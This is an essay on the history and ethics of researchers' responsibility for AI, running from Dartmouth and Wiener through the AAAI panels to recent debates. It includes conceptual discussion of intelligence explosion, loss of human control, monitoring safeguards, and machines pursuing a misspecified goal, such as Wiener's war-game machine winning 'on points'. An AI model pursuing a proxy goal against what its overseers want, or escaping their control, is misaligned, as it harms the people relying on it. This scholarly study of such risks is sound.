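# Beneficial AI as a research goal: why AI researchers have asked for guidelines for their own field

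## How the goal of AI research became a question for its researchers

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build machines that do things that people use intelligence to do, such as translating a sentence, recognising a face or planning a route. Since the 1940s, some of them have argued that their work should aim to benefit society as well as to build more powerful machines, and that their profession should agree on moral and social guidelines for it. Colleagues have replied that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of research, or that computer scientists aren't competent to judge its social consequences.

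Here, "the field" means the people and organizations that do AI research, including universities, companies, conferences and professional societies such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which holds a large annual conference. "Capability" means how well a system performs tasks, whatever the tasks are for. A program that solves more mathematics problems than its predecessor is more capable, whether or not the answers are useful.

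Beneficial AI is AI whose effects on people are good on balance. A system that helps doctors catch cancers early, with few false alarms, would be a fairly clear example. Most cases are less clear because the same system can help some people and hurt others. Moral philosophers also disagree about what "beneficial" means, as AAAI (2025) noted in a panel report on the future of AI research. The panel also gave an example of how easily a capable system can be made harmful. A system meant to avoid highly toxic molecules can generate them once someone flips a sign in it.

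A field-level guideline is a norm addressed to all AI researchers, such as an agreement across the field not to build lethal autonomous drones. The term does not cover laws, a single company's policy, or one engineer's refusal to work on drones.

### The goal in the Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, looking for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The project was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

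This goal concerns capability. The seven topics that follow it, from neural networks to randomness in creative thought, also concern what machines might do and how. Machines in 1955 could do very little of what the proposal describes, and its four signatories thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write the programs, so it would be unfair to read their focus on capability as indifference to the consequences.

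In their proposal, McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well defined if a machine can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Many capabilities can be tested this way, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a system does society good. McCarthy and colleagues also thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and listed this as a topic worth further study. By 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning about machines whose purposes diverge from their users', but capability remained the field's usual goal.

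### How researchers come by their goals

No committee sets the goals of AI research, but other people's preferences influence them, because researchers depend on others for funding, publication, ways of showing that a method works, and usually a salary.

Funders choose among projects before the work begins. According to the Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy took his idea for the workshop to the Rockefeller Foundation in early 1955. He and Claude Shannon, another of the proposers, met its director of biological and medical research, who was unsure whether the foundation would fund such a visionary project.

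NeurIPS and ICML have long been among the most prestigious places to publish in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn patterns from data. Other researchers review each paper submitted to these conferences and recommend whether to accept it, and acceptances count heavily in hiring and promotion. Researchers therefore write to please reviewers, so successful papers are good evidence of what the field rewards.

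For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from the two conferences for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line and marked every property presented as desirable. Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the papers. Sixty-eight never mentioned a societal need or impact, and only four made a rigorous attempt to connect the research to one. One paper discussed possible negative effects, and another mentioned that there might be some.

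The count covers influential papers rather than typical ones, and it ends in 2019. A researcher may also care a good deal about society but not mention it in a short technical paper. The annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper stressed, though they agreed better on whether it dealt with societal needs and harms. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one Birhane and colleagues found. Conference papers are short, and researchers used the limited space to write about performance.

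Researchers mostly show performance with benchmarks, which are standard tests for ranking systems. A benchmark is typically a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. MATH, for example, consists of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of programming tasks. Benchmarks let people compare two systems without having to trust either system's maker, but they become less reliable when a high score becomes the purpose of the work. The 2025 AAAI panel cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Researchers can tune a system to the test, or let test questions get into its training data, and the score then rises without a matching gain in ordinary use.

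Benchmarks also affect what researchers try next. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which researchers' emphasis on performance measures draws later work towards improving performance and away from other pursuits. This happens even in research with a declared social purpose. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) notes that papers in the application tracks of leading conferences still tend to rely exclusively on benchmark scores. A score on a set of stored X-rays, for example, does not measure whether hospital patients do better. Papers at IAAI, a conference for applied AI, usually give more varied evidence for their social claims, so the reliance on benchmarks elsewhere looks more like custom than necessity.

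### The move into companies

The last influence is the employer. Companies were involved from the start. Of the four people who signed the Dartmouth proposal, Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM. Companies' share of the leading work has since grown. Birhane and colleagues found authors with corporate affiliations on 24% of the most cited papers from 2008–09, and on 55% of those from 2018–19.

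The 2025 AAAI panel observed that more and more researchers work in companies because computing hardware is easier to get there. Cost is a large part of the reason, since better performance has often required larger models (trained AI systems), and larger models need more hardware.

The shift from universities to companies is now almost complete for the AI systems themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies alone produced 87, or 91.6%, and universities alone produced one. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, and two from elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or historical significance,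 so the list is not a census, but only a very different selection would reverse the result.

Universities, however, wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, by Stanford HAI's count. Among the 100 most cited papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. One possible explanation for both sets of figures is that companies now publish less of what they know. They do disclose less about their models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

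Universities still write most AI papers, while companies build nearly all of the systems that attract attention. This makes guidelines harder to enforce, because a conference can reject a paper that ignores its rules but has no such power over a company that never submits one.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, the field's main professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and 23 other researchers served on it. The brief that AAAI published covered fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and whether guidelines for research would be worth formulating. After several months of email and telephone calls, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, chosen partly in recognition of the 1975 meeting there at which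 molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the work of three subgroups. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges wanted more research on privacy, on collaboration between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns and reasons, though its members believed this had not yet happened. The subgroup on ethical and legal issues considered who would be liable when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen, and how people might respond to machines that display emotions they do not have.

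The remaining subgroup, on pace, concerns and control, dealt with the most dramatic possibilities, including an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good had made the argument for it decades earlier, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reproduces it. If a machine far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities, it could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

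The panel was sceptical overall about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. But the panellists also felt that more research into how to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different variants were.

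It is consistent to think an outcome unlikely and still want it studied. But Horvitz and Selman's reassurance seems somewhat stronger than their argument for it. They attached no probability to the outcomes in question and did not set out the rationale they wanted scientists to share. It is also awkward to tell the public that something is improbable when some colleagues think it still needs to be defined. The interim report proposes no guidelines for researchers.

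The field's history probably explains some of the confidence. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly found progress somewhat disappointing, and that the sense of urgency came from non-experts. The 2025 AAAI panel, which included both men, wrote that the field had gone through several "winters" after promising too much, and that its members had learned to avoid speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. The sceptics of 2009 therefore had professional reasons for caution apart from the evidence, though this does not show that they were wrong.

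In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) described a new programme at Stanford University that would report on AI and society every five years for a century. He wrote that anxieties about loss of control needed study even if they proved unwarranted. He also wrote that people were dying because useful AI methods were slow to reach hospitals and roads, and he thought the harm from such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced.

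### What changed in about five years

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2008–09 that developments needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. He wrote that "5 years later" sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

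His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of effort. Earlier researchers had written programs for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that information about the world would be available in usable form, but their robots could not really see or hear. Once a system could recognise what was in front of it, researchers could use all those older techniques.

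The advance in perception came from deep learning, which uses large neural networks. These are layered systems of simple units that adjust their connections as they learn from examples. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power than was available then. Selman said that the field had not predicted this success, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came. He also pointed to data from large numbers of ordinary people, and to commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field.

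Selman's "a good fraction" is an insider's impression rather than a survey result, but it carries some weight because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. Other signs point the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) reports that leading AI developers from universities and companies met economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan in January 2015 to find research that would increase AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls. An open letter of the same year had the same aim. Good's argument was the same one that the panel had considered in 2009, but the evidence about the pace of AI progress had changed.

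Although researchers agreed that the question mattered, Selman reported no consensus on what to do about human-level AI. He thought the field could agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because driverless cars and trading systems also need autonomy. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems, either provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor them as they run. Verification research, which the 2009 panel had recommended alongside its reassurance, had become a leading proposal. In a later letter on AAAI's website, nineteen past, current and incoming presidents of the society, including Horvitz and Selman, asked the field to expand its work on safety, ethics and societal effects.

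Selman's slides also list things machines could not yet do, such as working out whether "it" means the ball or the table in a sentence about a large ball crashing through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. This is still some way short of the intelligence explosion Good described, but it makes his premise about machines designing machines a practical matter.

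Some researchers have now said what they think the goal of AI research should be. The 2025 AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, most of them in the field. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that 77% preferred prioritizing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. But 67% of the respondents were mainly affiliated with universities and only 19% with corporate laboratories, so the survey mostly reflects the preferences of people who do not build the leading systems. One respondent, evidently a teacher, was frustrated that students graduated and then did the opposite of what the world needed.

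## Are researchers responsible for what their work is used for?

Most respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey preferred research with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, but a preference isn't an obligation. Researchers would have an obligation if they were responsible, at least in part, for what other people do with their results. The argument that they are has four steps:

1. Researchers contribute causally to later uses of their work.
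2. They can foresee some of those uses.
3. They could choose differently, and their choice would make a difference.
4. So they share responsibility for those uses.

The conclusion also needs the moral premise that people who knowingly help bring about an outcome they could have helped prevent are partly responsible for it. Few people would dispute this about someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend. With research, the dispute is mostly about whether the facts are similar. The conclusion is fairly modest, since a researcher can share responsibility without reducing that of the general or the company that uses the result. Two thirds of the researchers in a University College London survey held makers responsible, but a majority can be wrong, and each step of the argument has had able critics.

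### Wiener's refusal and his doubts

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent part of the Second World War designing an anti-aircraft gun that could aim itself. This work led him and his colleagues to develop cybernetics, the study of systems that measure the results of their own actions and correct them. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* describes other projects of his, including a glove to turn speech into touch for deaf people and an artificial lung controlled by the patient's own nervous system. Because the same theory contributed to both the gun and the lung, it's hard to say whether Wiener should have done the research, even though its effects are easy to show.

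After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not always innocent, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

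Wiener was confident that he would be contributing to something terrible and that he could foresee it, but much less confident that refusing would make a difference. The government owned the paper and the engineer could ask the government for it, so Wiener admitted that his protest was only "pro forma". Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*. He thought that Wiener's critics reasoned better than Wiener did, though their moral standards were lower.

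Wiener's forecast was also too simple. He was right that governments would build and use guided missiles, but he wrote that these weapons could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give civilians at home no protection. Armies have since fired guided missiles at cities, and have also used them to shoot down bombers and other missiles.

A year later, Wiener (1948) wrote in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book on the subject, that he and his colleagues could not suppress the new science, and that trying to would only leave its development to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the letter was about one weapon and the book was about a whole science with many uses. A person can decline to help with a missile while believing that nobody can stop the study of feedback.

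Wiener still thought researchers should make sure that many people understood where the work was heading, and confine their own efforts to fields such as physiology, far from war and exploitation. He had already tried to warn the American labour movement that machines would devalue routine mental work as the steam shovel had devalued digging. One or two senior union officials listened sympathetically, but nothing came of it, because union leaders knew about pay disputes and working conditions and were unprepared for larger questions. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh what cybernetics added to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this a very slight hope.

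### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and research that nobody should do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, went further than Wiener and argued that nobody should do certain kinds of AI research. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's statements into questions. *A Computer and Its Man*, a RAND review of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, says the book's purpose is to show that computers ought not to do certain things and that some kinds of research ought not to happen.

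One of Weizenbaum's main examples was psychotherapy by computer. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) explained his objection by comparing therapy with surgery. A surgeon has to treat a body as an object while cutting into it, but should keep seeing the patient as a whole person, and nobody should ever encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects. Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would do this. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, a brain operation that "cures" certain mental disorders but does terrible harm, and he thought that the image of human beings it would spread would do too much damage to human culture.

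The response was to a hostile review by John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop and was now at Stanford University's AI laboratory. McCarthy had circulated a draft in the spring of 1976, and *Physics Today* printed a version the following January. McCarthy (1977) accused Weizenbaum of "moralistic invective" and complained that he wanted to forbid certain hypotheses, experiments and applications because they were "obscene", rather than because they were dangerous or wouldn't work. A reader protested, in *Physics Today*'s *Book-review complaint* (1977), that the magazine had chosen a reviewer whose own work the book severely criticised. This was a reasonable complaint about the editors, but it didn't answer McCarthy's arguments. Buchanan (1976), another Stanford computer scientist, was friendlier in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. He thought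 that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

Parts of the quarrel were personal or political. McCarthy said he would cut a remark about the book's debt to the "new left" unless he could put it more clearly, but he refused to drop the underlying point because he wanted to defend the Defense Department. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) also made two objections that anyone who wants to rule out a line of research has to answer. He asked for a definition of obscenity, and asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it. Researchers can't follow a prohibition if they can't tell in advance what it covers. He also worried about who would enforce such a prohibition. Once people regard some work as obscene, they start looking for ways to prevent it, and McCarthy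 believed that the technology assessment movement, which studied the social effects of new technology, was already seeking a power of approval over science.

Weizenbaum could partly answer the worry about enforcement. He wrote that people do not need experts to settle moral questions for them, and that they should discuss dangerous views rather than suppress them. He was therefore asking researchers to restrain themselves, not asking for a licensing board. But self-restraint makes the problem of definition worse, because each researcher would draw the line in a different place. A vague principle might also forbid more than intended. In an early draft of the review, McCarthy thought that Weizenbaum's dislike of analysing living systems into interacting parts would, if taken literally, rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally.

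They disagreed less about the example itself than the tone suggests. McCarthy agreed that lobotomy was bad if it destroyed essential parts of a personality, but he preferred to say that it therefore didn't cure anyone. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, and he wanted to debate whether it would be immoral even with medicine's usual tests for efficacy and side effects.

Researchers running such tests can count the patients whose depression lifts and ask them how they see themselves. They can't easily measure the harm Weizenbaum had in mind, which was a slow change in what a whole society thinks a person is. So his objection did appeal to consequences, contrary to McCarthy's summary, but they were diffuse ones that nobody knew how to measure. Researchers should probably give such harms some weight. But these harms are weak grounds for forbidding a line of work, because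 a critic could allege similar damage from almost any new technology.

### Whether tools are neutral

Many researchers would say they only make tools, and users decide what to do with them. In the magazine feature *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife. A knife can be a weapon in the wrong hands, but nobody would ban knives for that reason.

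According to this objection, the toolmaker may contribute to the harm, but the user's free decision transfers all of the responsibility to the user. But more than one person can be responsible for the same harm. Someone who sells a knife to a man shouting that he will stab his neighbour has done something wrong, and the man is no less guilty for it. Ordinary knife sellers are innocent because nearly all their customers want to cook, and the sellers can't identify the few who don't. The comparison therefore suits tools that have mostly harmless uses and whose misusers can't be identified beforehand. It fits Wiener's case badly, because the man who wanted the paper had told him that he was working on missiles.

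Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI research to civil engineering. He remarked that nobody would allow civil engineers to design a bridge and leave others to worry about whether it stays up (Conn, 2017, *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). The comparison is persuasive for systems that fail at their intended purpose. If a program for reading scans misses cancers in patients unlike those in its training data, its designers were probably in the best position to discover the problem.

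Misuse is different from malfunction, because an AI system that helps a government track its critics may be working exactly as its designers intended. People don't blame the engineer when bank robbers escape over a sound bridge. AI researchers also have no standard for being good for society that compares to civil engineers' calculations of the load a bridge has to carry. Russell's comparison supports a duty to build systems that work safely, but holding researchers responsible for what people do with those systems takes a further argument.

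Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard University, said in the same article that it isn't acceptable to make very powerful tools and leave it to someone else whether people use them for good or ill. If the outcome is always somebody else's problem, he argued, events will take the easiest course, and the tools will give more power to people who already have it. Wiener had written something similar about power in 1948.

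Greene's argument depends on the factual claim that the benefits of new technology do not reliably spread without deliberate effort. If they did, researchers who stayed neutral would do little harm. A few companies control the leading AI systems, which gives his claim some support, although ordinary users have also benefited from those systems. Greene also asks each person to do only what they can. The head of a laboratory can choose its projects and customers, while a new employee may be able to do little more than raise a concern in a meeting.

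### How much researchers can foresee

One objection is that nobody can be responsible for consequences that were impossible to foresee, and research is by nature hard to predict. This objection is strongest for early work. As Conn noted, AI researchers spent most of the field's history just trying to get their programs to work, and the results were too limited to threaten anyone. Someone who improved neural network training in the mid-1980s could not have listed what people would do with neural networks in 2026.

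It's easier to foresee a kind of use than a particular event, though. In the 1970s, when the US Defense Department was funding research on speech recognition, Weizenbaum predicted that governments and other large organizations would use it for snooping. McCarthy took him to mean that the department was funding the research to snoop on telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied having said this. He was predicting what organizations would do with speech recognition once they had it, whatever the sponsor intended.

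His evidence was a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency eavesdropped on virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the country, and sorted them by computer. He inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet process speech. The agency thus had a motive and an established practice, and the research would remove the technical obstacle to extending that practice. He did not have to predict a date or name a culprit to see this. Researchers can often foresee this much, and the objection that uses are unpredictable doesn't excuse them from trying.

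A researcher who foresees a harmful use still has to weigh it against the good ones. McCarthy (1986) made this point in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, when Weizenbaum criticised scientists who worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to defend against nuclear missiles. McCarthy thought the programme made nuclear war less likely and would increase the number of survivors if war came. He expected that if Weizenbaum won converts, war would become more likely and fewer people would survive it. He argued that moral criticism of the scientists was unwarranted unless it addressed these opinions, which he thought most Americans shared.

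McCarthy was right that a critic of a weapons programme has to say what would probably happen without it. But he asked too little of the scientists. Their sincere belief that their work prevents war is a defence only if they have made a reasonable effort to check that belief, and people whose salaries depend on a programme have a motive to think well of it.

Employers can also make it harder for researchers to foresee how their work will be used. During the war, military agencies restricted what scientists could tell one another, sometimes even on the same project. Wiener feared that this policy would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" if it continued in peacetime. Someone who sees only part of a project can't easily judge its purpose. Employees who improve a general-purpose AI model may similarly not know who its customers are. This moves some of the responsibility to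 the managers who withhold that information, but it also gives employees a reason to ask for it.

### If someone else would do it anyway

The most awkward objection to refusing work is that a colleague will do it instead. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, one scientist said the development of computers was like a river flowing to the sea, in that people can build dams and control the flow but will drown if they try to stop it. In a large and well-paid field, the objection is at least partly true of almost any individual. How much it matters depends on how long the employer takes to find a replacement and how careful the replacement is.

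Suppose that a surveillance system will send 100 innocent people to prison every month until a court closes it on a fixed date. If it launches on schedule, it will run for ten years and imprison 12,000 people. Building it takes equal work from fifty researchers. One of them refuses, and her employer needs a month to replace her, which delays the launch by a month and spares 100 people. If she had taken part, her equal share of the harm would have been 12,000 divided by 50, or 240 people.

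These two measures of her responsibility can lead to different decisions. Suppose that by staying in her job she could also repair a fault in another product that would otherwise injure 150 people as badly, and that nobody else would notice it. She should stay if we go by the harm she can avert, because staying would prevent 150 injuries and leaving would prevent 100, but she should leave if we go by her share, because by staying she would become responsible for 240 injuries in order to prevent 150.

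More generally, suppose a system with *N* equal contributors would do harm *h* per month for *T* months, and one person's refusal to work on it delays it by *d* months. The refusal prevents *hd* of harm, while one person's share of the total harm is *hT/N*. The share is larger than the harm prevented when *N* is less than *T/d*, which is 120 in this example.

| Equal contributors | People spared by a one-month delay | One contributor's share of the harm |
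|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 100 | 240 |
| 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 100 | 24 |

With 500 contributors, the disagreement can go the other way. If the researcher could save only 60 people by staying, she should leave if we judge by the harm she can avert, but stay if we judge by her share.

The estimate that refusing spares 100 people depends on some generous assumptions. If the system would run for ten years whenever it started, a month's delay would only postpone the harm, unless opponents used the month to stop it. The replacement might also be less careful, as Wiener feared in 1948. If that raised the monthly harm by 2%, from 100 people to 102, the remaining 119 months would add 238 victims. After subtracting the 100 people spared by the delay, the refusal would put 138 more people in prison than if the original researcher had stayed. A more careful replacement would have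 the opposite effect.

For a person deciding what to do, the harm averted seems the better guide, because it compares what would happen in each case. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that counting shares of a total is a mistake in moral arithmetic. But if the employer could replace any of the fifty instantly, each could truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing, even though together they would have built a system that imprisoned 12,000 people. If all fifty refused together and the employer could not replace them all, they would prevent the whole harm. The objection is therefore much stronger against a lone refusal than against a joint one.

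The fact that someone else would do the work is also a poor excuse for taking part. If another contract killer would have accepted the job, the victim might have died anyway, but that has almost no bearing on the guilt of the one who did it. And a researcher who is easy to replace on a harmful project gives up little by leaving it for work where she would be harder to replace. For these reasons, Wiener's move towards physiology makes sense even if it did not delay any missiles.

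### Blame, care and speaking out

People disagree partly because they use "responsible" to mean several things. A researcher is to blame for past harm only if she knew of it, or should have known, and could reasonably have acted otherwise. A duty of care obliges her to look for likely harms and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It grows with her control over the system and her closeness to its use. A duty to speak out comes from knowing something other people need to know. She can have it even if she has done nothing wrong and can't stop the project herself.

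Researchers can't be blamed for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, but they still have a duty to keep looking for harms as the work gets nearer to use. The objection that someone else would do the work anyway weakens the case that resigning will help. It has less effect on the duty to warn, because a replacement may well keep quiet. Wiener wrote that he was glad his paper was hard to get, since this let him raise a serious moral issue, and he sent his letter to other scientists so that they could make their own decisions. The letter worked rather well as a way of speaking out, though it did almost nothing to keep the paper from an aircraft company.

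A theorist of optimisation might prove that a method finds good solutions in fewer steps. Engineers might then use her theorem to train systems that read scans, recommend videos or choose bombing targets. She contributes to all of these, but she can foresee them only in general terms and can't publish the theorem for hospitals alone, so it would be unreasonable to blame her for the targeting. Her duty of care is also light, and is mostly to choose her problems with some thought and describe her results honestly. If she learned that an army was relying on her method where its guarantees don't hold, she would have a duty to say so.

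Someone who believes that faster progress in AI is itself dangerous will think the researcher can foresee the harm, because her theorem is meant to speed up training. Whether that makes her work objectionable depends on whether more capable systems are on balance good for people, and her distance from any particular user doesn't settle that.

An engineer who builds a face-recognition system for the police has far more control. If the system wrongly matches two different faces once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million faces will produce about ten false matches on average. The engineer can calculate this before any officer uses the system. He can also raise the threshold for a match, test whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, and warn customers that a match isn't proof of identity. Russell's comparison with a bridge applies almost exactly to this engineer, who deserves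 some of the blame if he skips these steps and an innocent person goes to prison.

Careful engineering will not help a protester whom the system identifies correctly. It makes the system better at identifying protesters, so the engineer has to ask whether he should build it for the police at all. The answer depends on what the police may lawfully do with the system and how closely anyone checks them, which he can find out at least in outline. If the police later break their promises, he may be one of the few outsiders who know.

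Lines of control were less clear in a 2025 case. That April, two software engineers, Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event to protest its sale of cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Aboussad, who worked on the company's AI platform, wrote to colleagues that nobody had told her Microsoft would sell her work to that military. Microsoft fired Aboussad and ended the employment of Agrawal, who had already given notice, immediately. The next month, the company said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

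If Aboussad's account is right, that is a reason not to blame her for what she did before she found out. Neither engineer controlled the contracts, so taking care in their own work could have achieved little, and they could only speak out or leave. In September 2025, after journalists reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The press reports prompted that decision, and it's hard to say how much the staff protests added. Agrawal's departure by itself probably delayed nothing, since a company of Microsoft's size can replace one engineer quickly. As with Wiener's letter, any effect it had came from the attention it drew.

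## Why a more capable system is not always a more beneficial one

A system can do harm even if its builders mean well and nobody uses it maliciously or carelessly. This happens when the goal people give the system differs from what they want, and the system is good enough at pursuing that goal for the difference to matter. This possibility is probably the best reason to doubt that research aimed only at capability will automatically produce beneficial AI.

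### Wiener's warning in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave an early and fairly complete version of the argument. He began by rejecting the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Many people took this belief to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

Wiener answered with the example of machines that play games. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, and picks the legal move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them. The programmers knew every rule in the program, but they could not foresee its moves or the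 weights it would end up with.

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later. He worried that they would do so too late, because a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it is doing it. Even a working off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operators may not know when to press it. Wiener pointed out that patients with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder, may similarly have good muscles but be unable to stand, because they can't feel what position they are in.

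The delay matters most when the goal is wrong. A computer that decides when to launch nuclear missiles would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Someone would have to define what counts as winning those games. Wiener warned that if this definition differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything people cared about, including national survival.

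He also gave a more ordinary example, in which an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles after 180 days. Doubling the factory's output without increasing sales would leave him with 25.2 million after the same delay, 3.5 times as many.

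Nothing in this example happens very fast, and a manager who visited the warehouse once a week would have noticed the problem. Speed is only part of the more general trouble, which is that a machine can do a lot of work before anyone compares the results with what they wanted.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes a 1949 article, never printed by the *New York Times*, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask them to do and not what people ought to ask. By 1960 he advised that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily interrupt should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

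### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he defended the belief that Wiener had rejected. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

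Samuel's own program complicates his claim. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, recounts that the program began beating him quite early on. Samuel had given it the rules of the game and a procedure for learning, but he could hardly have planned the moves that beat him. His instructions and the games it had played still caused everything the program did. His claim is therefore true as an account of what caused the program's moves, but not if it means he could foresee them. Wiener's warning requires only that people lack that foresight.

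The warning doesn't depend on machines having wills, either. When the bottle factory ruins its owner, every step follows from his instruction under rules a programmer wrote, as Samuel described.

Samuel had a better case against Wiener's claim, elsewhere in the article, that machines were coming closer to dominating people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, but a slave has aims of his own, and nothing about a checkers program suggested that it had any. Samuel was also right to keep attention on the programmer, because people who blame a machine can easily forget who gave it its instructions.

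In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, he still thought so. In draft comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. This was a reasonable reading of the record in 1981. But most computers of that time did narrow jobs under close supervision, so their good record is weak evidence about machines that act on their own.

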